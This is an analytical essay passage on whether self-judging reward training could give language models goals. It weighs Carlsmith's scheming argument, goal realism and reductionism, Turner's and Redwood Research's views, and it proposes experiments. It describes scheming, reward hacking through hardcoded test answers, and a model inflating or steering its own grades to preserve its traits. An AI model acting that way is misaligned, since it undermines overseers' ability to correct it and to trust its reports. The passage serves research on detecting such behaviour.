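Training can make a model more sycophantic without giving it any goal. Deciding whether a model has a goal requires an account of what goals are. The two accounts introduced earlier, goal realism and goal reductionism, come from a dispute about scheming. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) uses "scheming" to mean that an AI does well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs.

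### Counting possible goals

One argument for expecting scheming is based on the number of goals that would lead a model to do well in training. Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins. A model that wants gold coins will do well, and so will one that wants reward, but these are fairly specific goals. A schemer could want almost anything in the long run, such as paperclips or happiness, because doing well in training would help it pursue that goal later. Schemers therefore far outnumber the other models that would do well, so training will probably produce one.

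Carlsmith sets out this argument but doubts the strict version, because training doesn't pick models at random. Even if schemer-like goals outnumbered others 2¹⁰⁰ to one, 100 training steps could offset this if each step halved the set of remaining goals. He gives more weight to a looser version, in which scheming deserves a substantial probability because so many goals would lead to it and nobody has a strong reason to think training would avoid it. He puts the probability of scheming at about 25%, but only for a model that is already goal-directed, understands its situation and is somewhat more capable than people.

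The essay that introduced the terms "goal realism" and "goal reductionism" argues against the counting argument, and puts the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. It applies the counting argument's reasoning to a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so almost every function that fits the examples gives wrong answers to nearly all the other problems. Counting functions would therefore suggest that the network can't learn to add, yet such networks do get new problems right. The essay concludes that not knowing which possibilities are favoured doesn't justify treating them as equally likely.

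Critics reply that this comparison should instead count settings of a network's weights, since those are what training adjusts. Far more settings may implement a simple rule like addition than any particular table of arbitrary answers, so counting settings might correctly predict that networks generalise. But nobody knows how many settings correspond to schemers, so this reply supports counting as a method without showing that scheming is likely.

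### Goals as causes and goals as summaries

Belrose, who co-wrote the essay, calls its attack on goal realism "an argument in the alternative". If it is always a mistake to treat unknown possibilities as equally likely, the counting argument fails whatever goals are. But the philosopher Michael Huemer allows such reasoning for the variables that explain the others, so one could still count goals if they explain a model's behaviour. The attack on goal realism is meant to rule this out.

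In the simplest form of realism about goals, a network has one part that stores its goal and a general-purpose part that works out how to reach it. Changing the stored goal would redirect everything the network does. Reductionists think a network instead learns many habits, each triggered by particular circumstances, and that people say it has a goal when that is a convenient way to summarize those habits.

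Reductionists argue that training a whole network at once generally works better than assembling separately trained parts, so there is little reason to expect a separate slot for goals. They also argue that there is a limit to how precise a goal can be. A frog that snaps at flies also snaps at small black dots, and where the frog evolved, the dots were usually flies. Reductionists see no hidden fact about which of the two the frog is after. They also argue that a goal cannot change unless behaviour changes in at least some possible situation.

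Carlsmith's report distinguishes "clean" goal-directedness, which involves a separable goal, from "messy" goal-directedness, which emerges from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires. He suspects that people are somewhere between the two. A person may take a cookie from a jar without deciding to, but can also plan a task they have never done before. People also deceive each other and seek power, so showing that a model has no separable goal would not show that it can't do these things.

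The essay calls realism unfalsifiable, but whether it is depends on how well researchers can examine networks. If changing one internal state redirected a model's behaviour in many unrelated situations, it would be strange to call that state only a summary. Researchers can use the removal and steering tests described earlier to look for such states.

### A five-step argument for goal formation

An evaluator inside the model would be a good candidate for such a state. The following argument that self-reward training turns an evaluator into a goal is reconstructed from separate parts of the debate. A model "consults" an evaluator when the evaluator's estimate steers what the model writes.

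1. Self-reward training favours responses that an evaluator scores highly.
2. The evaluator lies in the same weights that write the responses.
3. Text that the model writes by consulting the evaluator scores higher than text it writes without consulting it.
4. Training therefore favours consulting the evaluator.
5. An evaluator that the model consults across many situations is a goal.

The argument works only if "evaluator" means the same thing throughout. With a certainty reward, only a formula outside the network scores the responses, so premise 2 has no support. With self-judgment, the grades are computed using the model's weights, and premises 1 and 2 are both true as long as the judge and the policy share weights.

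#### Reward as a cause of habits

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning need not pursue reward. Suppose people press a button to reward a robot whenever it puts trash in a bin. Each update strengthens whatever led to the reward, such as recognising trash and reaching for it. Even if the robot later discovers that the button causes the updates, it has no established habit of acting to get the button pressed.

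The same reasoning applies to a model that grades its own answer five out of five. The update strengthens whatever produced the answer, perhaps a habit of including an example. If answers with examples reliably get fives, training selects for including examples just as strongly as it selects for getting fives. Premise 1 therefore describes the updates correctly, but it doesn't show that the model comes to aim at high grades.

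Turner's argument is about policy-gradient methods, such as PPO and GRPO. Turner originally assumed that a system would know nothing about reward early in training. But language models have already read about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins, and Turner now accepts that training could strengthen their existing reasoning about reward. Self-judgment makes this easier, because the model also practises applying a grading standard. If it writes "a complete answer should cover cost too" while reasoning, and the finished answer earns a high grade, the update strengthens the habit of asking what a complete answer needs.

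Turner and Gwern disagree about how widely the argument applies. *When is reward ever the optimization target* asks for proofs or experiments that would show which algorithms produce systems that optimise for reward. Reward hacking is the obvious evidence for Gwern's side. Turner replies that a model that hardcodes the expected test answers has found an unintended way to pass the tests, which doesn't show that it cares about the reward itself. A habit of exploiting tests and a desire for reward would produce the same behaviour in that example, so the example can't be used to tell them apart.

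#### When consulting an evaluator pays

Premise 3 is weakest for certainty and agreement rewards. As the mathematical section showed, a table of probabilities can reach the maximum reward by sharpening, even though it has nothing to consult. Early gains from self-judgment don't require the model to consult anything either. If a model writes answers worth 2, 3 and 4 points equally often, it can raise its average from 3 to 4 by always writing the 4-point kind.

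Consulting its evaluator helps a model more when the prompts vary too much for any set of habits to cover them. Suppose a model consults it in 1% of its responses, and those responses receive 0.1 more reward than the rest. Under the update rule used earlier for majority voting, with β = 1, each round multiplies the odds of consulting by e^0.1, or about 1.11. After 46 rounds, the model consults its evaluator in half of its responses.

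But ordinary habits also improve with practice, which reduces the advantage of consulting the evaluator. If the advantage halves every 10 rounds, consulting levels off at about 4% of responses. If the training covers ten kinds of task, and habits learned on one don't help with the others, each habit gets a tenth of the practice, so the advantage halves only every 100 rounds. In that case, if skill at consulting does carry over between tasks, the model consults its evaluator in half of its responses after about 55 rounds and eventually in nearly all of them.

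These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why premise 4 requires consulting to keep its early advantage until it becomes common. That is more likely with varied training. Yuan and colleagues trained their self-judging model on instructions about many subjects, whereas most experiments with certainty rewards used only mathematics.

The model must also be able to use the evaluator while writing, without the finished answer and grading instructions that a judge has. Zhou's judge had both and still often failed to use its knowledge. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering has more opportunity to evaluate a draft, so premise 3 is more plausible for models that reason at length.

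#### Whether a consulted evaluator is a goal

Even an evaluator that affects everything a system does may not describe what the system pursues. The essay on counting arguments describes a hypothetical hospital planning system in which a language model proposes plans for an operation and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. If the model proposes only a few plans, the chosen plan is mostly ordinary, because the model writes ordinary plans. If it proposes a huge number, the system might find a plan that exploits a flaw in the classifier, such as cleaning the room forever and never operating.

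Suppose one proposal in 10,000 has this flaw. The chance that at least one proposal has it is about 0.1% among 10 proposals and nearly 100% among 100,000. The classifier's standard is the same in both cases, but the hospital gets very different plans. Neither system would necessarily produce a clever way to prevent lawsuits, such as intimidating patients, because the classifier learned from ordinary medical plans and may not score such a scheme especially well.

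*Two notions of a goal* distinguishes two meanings of "goal" that premise 5 treats as one. A target state is something an agent acts to bring about, such as eating an ice cream. A success metric is a quantity that represents how valuable a state is, such as the reward signal that eating the ice cream produces. In reply to Turner, the post argues that reward is a success metric even if it is not a target state. Its main reason is that an agent that keeps learning must weigh the rewards it already knows how to get against the value of exploring, which requires a common measure.

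An evaluator that the model consults would still give it a success metric after training, unlike a reward that the training program calculates. But the states the model tries to bring about also depend on what it can think of and what it expects to happen.

Reductionists have a more basic objection to premise 5. They think that once we have described how the evaluator works and what the model does in every situation, there is no further fact about whether the evaluator is a goal. They may be right, but the word "goal" can still be useful. For example, someone who assumes that a chess program is trying to win can predict its moves in positions that nobody has listed. A reductionist can accept such predictions without believing that the program contains a separate goal.

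A better version of premise 5 would therefore add two conditions to frequent consultation. Changing the evaluator should redirect behaviour in many situations, including new ones, and the model should find other ways to meet the evaluator's standard when the usual way fails. A realist could call such an evaluator a goal because it causes the behaviour, and a reductionist could do so because describing it as a goal summarises the behaviour well. They would still disagree about what goals are, but could agree on which experiments to run.

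### Different motives that fit the same training

Training might give a model a motive even if the evaluator itself does not become one. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, published in January 2026, builds on the behavioural selection model, a way of working out what kinds of motive would lead a model to behave in ways that training reinforces. It identifies three families. Fitness-seekers want reward, or something else closely tied to keeping their influence on the model's behaviour. Schemers want that influence as a means to a later end. The third family is a mixture of narrower motives and habits that happen to work well in training.

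A fitness-seeker, a schemer and a model with the right habits could all earn the same grades when a model judges its own answers. The fitness-seeker would write what it expects the judge to like, and the schemer would do the same to gain power later. The model with the right habits might begin with a direct answer, give an example and keep a friendly tone because such answers scored well. Rising grades therefore can't be used to tell which of the three a model is. The behavioural selection model treats motives as a way to predict behaviour and doesn't assume that each has its own mechanism, so reductionists can use it too.

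Redwood Research argues that wanting reward is only one of several similarly plausible forms of fitness-seeking. A model might instead want each action to be reinforced, or want to be the version that developers deploy. Most of the methods covered here give one reward at the end of a response, and every action shares it, so training can't distinguish a model that wants reward for the whole response from one that wants each action to be reinforced.

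An "honest test" could distinguish some of the other possible goals. Developers truthfully offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful or useless, and the model can infer that accepting may keep it from being deployed. A pure reward-seeker would accept, while a model whose goal is to be deployed would refuse. The test fails if the model doesn't believe the offer, and training against bad results could teach it not to believe such offers.

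Self-judgment complicates these predictions because the model grades its own answers. Redwood Research defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward, so grading is a separate episode if it is rewarded separately. A reward-seeker rewarded for accurate grades would then give its own bad answers low grades. If the answer and the grade share a reward equal to the grade, as in the experiment by Africa and Ting, a reward-seeker would inflate the grade. In the loop by Yuan and colleagues, grading is not rewarded, so the desire for reward gives the model no reason to inflate its grades or to grade honestly.

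A model that wants to keep its influence would have a reason to care about the grades it gives itself, because they decide which behaviour the next update strengthens. It could give high grades to answers that reflect its current motives. It would not have this direct control over rewards that came from outside. No experiment discussed here shows a model doing this, and simpler forms of grade inflation can occur without such a motive.

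### Three test cases

#### A model that writes one character

Suppose a certainty reward has led a model to answer every prompt with the character 0, with a probability of 0.9999. It earns almost the maximum reward for low entropy. Its behaviour fits equally well with a goal of being certain, being brief or writing 0.

Forbidding the character 0 would help to show whether the model pursues certainty or has only learned to output 0. A model that pursued certainty would switch to other highly predictable text. But if the trained model had spread its remaining probability evenly over 50,000 other tokens, it would choose among them at random, with an entropy of 10.8 nats, the highest possible for that many tokens. A real network would spread the remaining probability less evenly, but the reward gave the model no practice at finding certainty any other way.

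Premises 3 and 4 fail here because the model gets its reward without consulting anything. A realist can't identify an internal goal. A reductionist could still say that the model has the goal of writing 0, but this means no more than that it writes 0.

#### A frozen copy of the judge

In the second case, a frozen copy of the starting model grades the answers while training changes the policy. Premise 2 is false, strictly speaking, because the grader and the policy no longer have the same weights. But the policy started with the same ability to judge, so at first it would be able to predict the reward well by consulting its own judgment. Its judgments may drift away from the frozen copy's as training continues.

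Because of that drift, researchers could find pairs of answers that the frozen judge and the current model rank in opposite orders, and see which kind the current model tends to write. If it writes the kind that the frozen judge ranks higher, the reward has probably shaped its habits without the model using its own judgment. If it writes the kind that it ranks higher itself, despite the lower reward, it may be using that judgment. However, a model may also come to rank answers higher simply because they resemble its own writing, so this second result would need further checks.

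The researchers could also train a second policy with an unrelated judge of similar accuracy. If both policies changed in the same way, it would not matter that one judge began as a copy of the policy. The argument that this training gives a model goals would be no stronger than it is for ordinary training with an outside reward model.

#### An edited standard

The most convincing case would be a model whose ordinary writing changes when researchers edit only the standard it uses for judging. Suppose they alter its internal activations so that, as a judge, it prefers answers that cite their sources, and then ask it ordinary questions without grading instructions. If it begins to cite sources in answers about medicine, law and cooking, its writing probably depends on something it also uses to judge.

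The edit might instead have made the idea of sources more prominent in the network, which could affect judging and writing separately. Researchers could test this with an opposite edit that makes the judge penalise sources. The idea would be just as prominent, but a model that consults its judging standard when it writes should cite fewer sources.

Even this result could reflect a change in style rather than a new goal. To check, the researchers could make the preferred behaviour harder by taking away the model's search tool. A model acting from habit might then omit sources or invent them, while a model guided by the standard might ask the user for documents or say which claims it can't support. If it found such alternatives across many subjects, both the realist and the reductionist would have good reason to say it had a goal. The measurements described earlier include no such result for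 a model trained on its own rewards.

### Why self-judgment is the stronger candidate

When a model is rewarded for certainty, reinforcing a response makes it more probable and so raises its future reward, with no need for an evaluator. If training raises a response's probability from 0.5 to 0.6, its log-probability rises from −0.69 to −0.51, even though the wording is the same. By contrast, an answer that a judge grades three out of five keeps that grade however often the model writes it. To keep raising its grades, the model must eventually write better answers, or at least answers that the judge scores higher.

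A rubric that grades content, such as one that rewards useful answers, could guide a model on a question unlike any in training, if the model has learned to consult it. Agreement and low entropy offer much less guidance, because neither specifies what makes one answer better than another.

Self-judgment also starts from an existing ability to evaluate, which training could connect to the model's writing. Some methods reward accurate judging, which could make the model's evaluations more reliable and more useful to it when writing. Rewarding high grades directly, as in the wireheading experiment, would make the evaluations less useful, because a nearly constant grade can't guide writing.

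Certainty rewards could still affect a goal-like state if a model already uses its confidence to make decisions, as the experiments on abstention suggest some models do. Training might strengthen that use of confidence, but a model can earn the same reward just by making its text more predictable. Training on self-judgment is therefore more likely to give a model goals, although habits can also explain most of its known effects.

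### What would follow for scheming

An internal evaluator of the current response would fall far short of scheming, even if it counted as a goal. Carlsmith lists three requirements for scheming: the model must understand that it is in training and what the training rewards, care about consequences after the episode ends, and seek reward because it expects this to give it, or other AIs, more power later. A model that checks a paragraph against an internal standard of clarity before finishing it need not meet any of them.

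His estimate of 25% doesn't carry over to self-reward training either, because it assumes the model already has goals, while the five-step argument concerns only how a goal might form. The argument also doesn't show that the new goal would be long-term. Redwood Research gives a reason to expect the opposite. A schemer has to keep reasoning about why reward serves its later plans, and if that reasoning never affects behaviour during training, it may atrophy and leave a model that simply seeks reward.

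Self-judgment could make one of the requirements easier to meet if the grading standard concerns the distant future. Carlsmith points out that developers can try to train long-term goals in short episodes by rewarding actions that seem likely to have good long-term results. His example is harmlessness training, where a model should refuse to help build a bomb even if the bomb would not go off for a decade. Such judgments are imprecise, so they may reward several long-term goals equally. When the model makes the judgments itself, its misunderstanding of the standard also affects which of those goals training reinforces.

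A model could then care about later consequences and still be honest about it. It would become a schemer only if it also treated good grades as a way to gain power. A model found to consult no evaluator could still be unsafe, because habits alone can produce deception and other harm. Reductionism doesn't remove this risk, because it is a claim about what a goal is and doesn't address which habits training produces.

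A scheming model would have a reason to manipulate its own grades, so researchers could look for scheming in how a model judges its own answers. They could ask it to grade the same answers many times, truthfully telling it in some cases that the grades will train its successor and in others that nobody will use them. If the grades changed only when they could protect one of the model's existing traits, that would be evidence of a motive that extends beyond the current response. Researchers would still have to rule out simpler explanations, such as the model grading more carefully when told that the grades matter.
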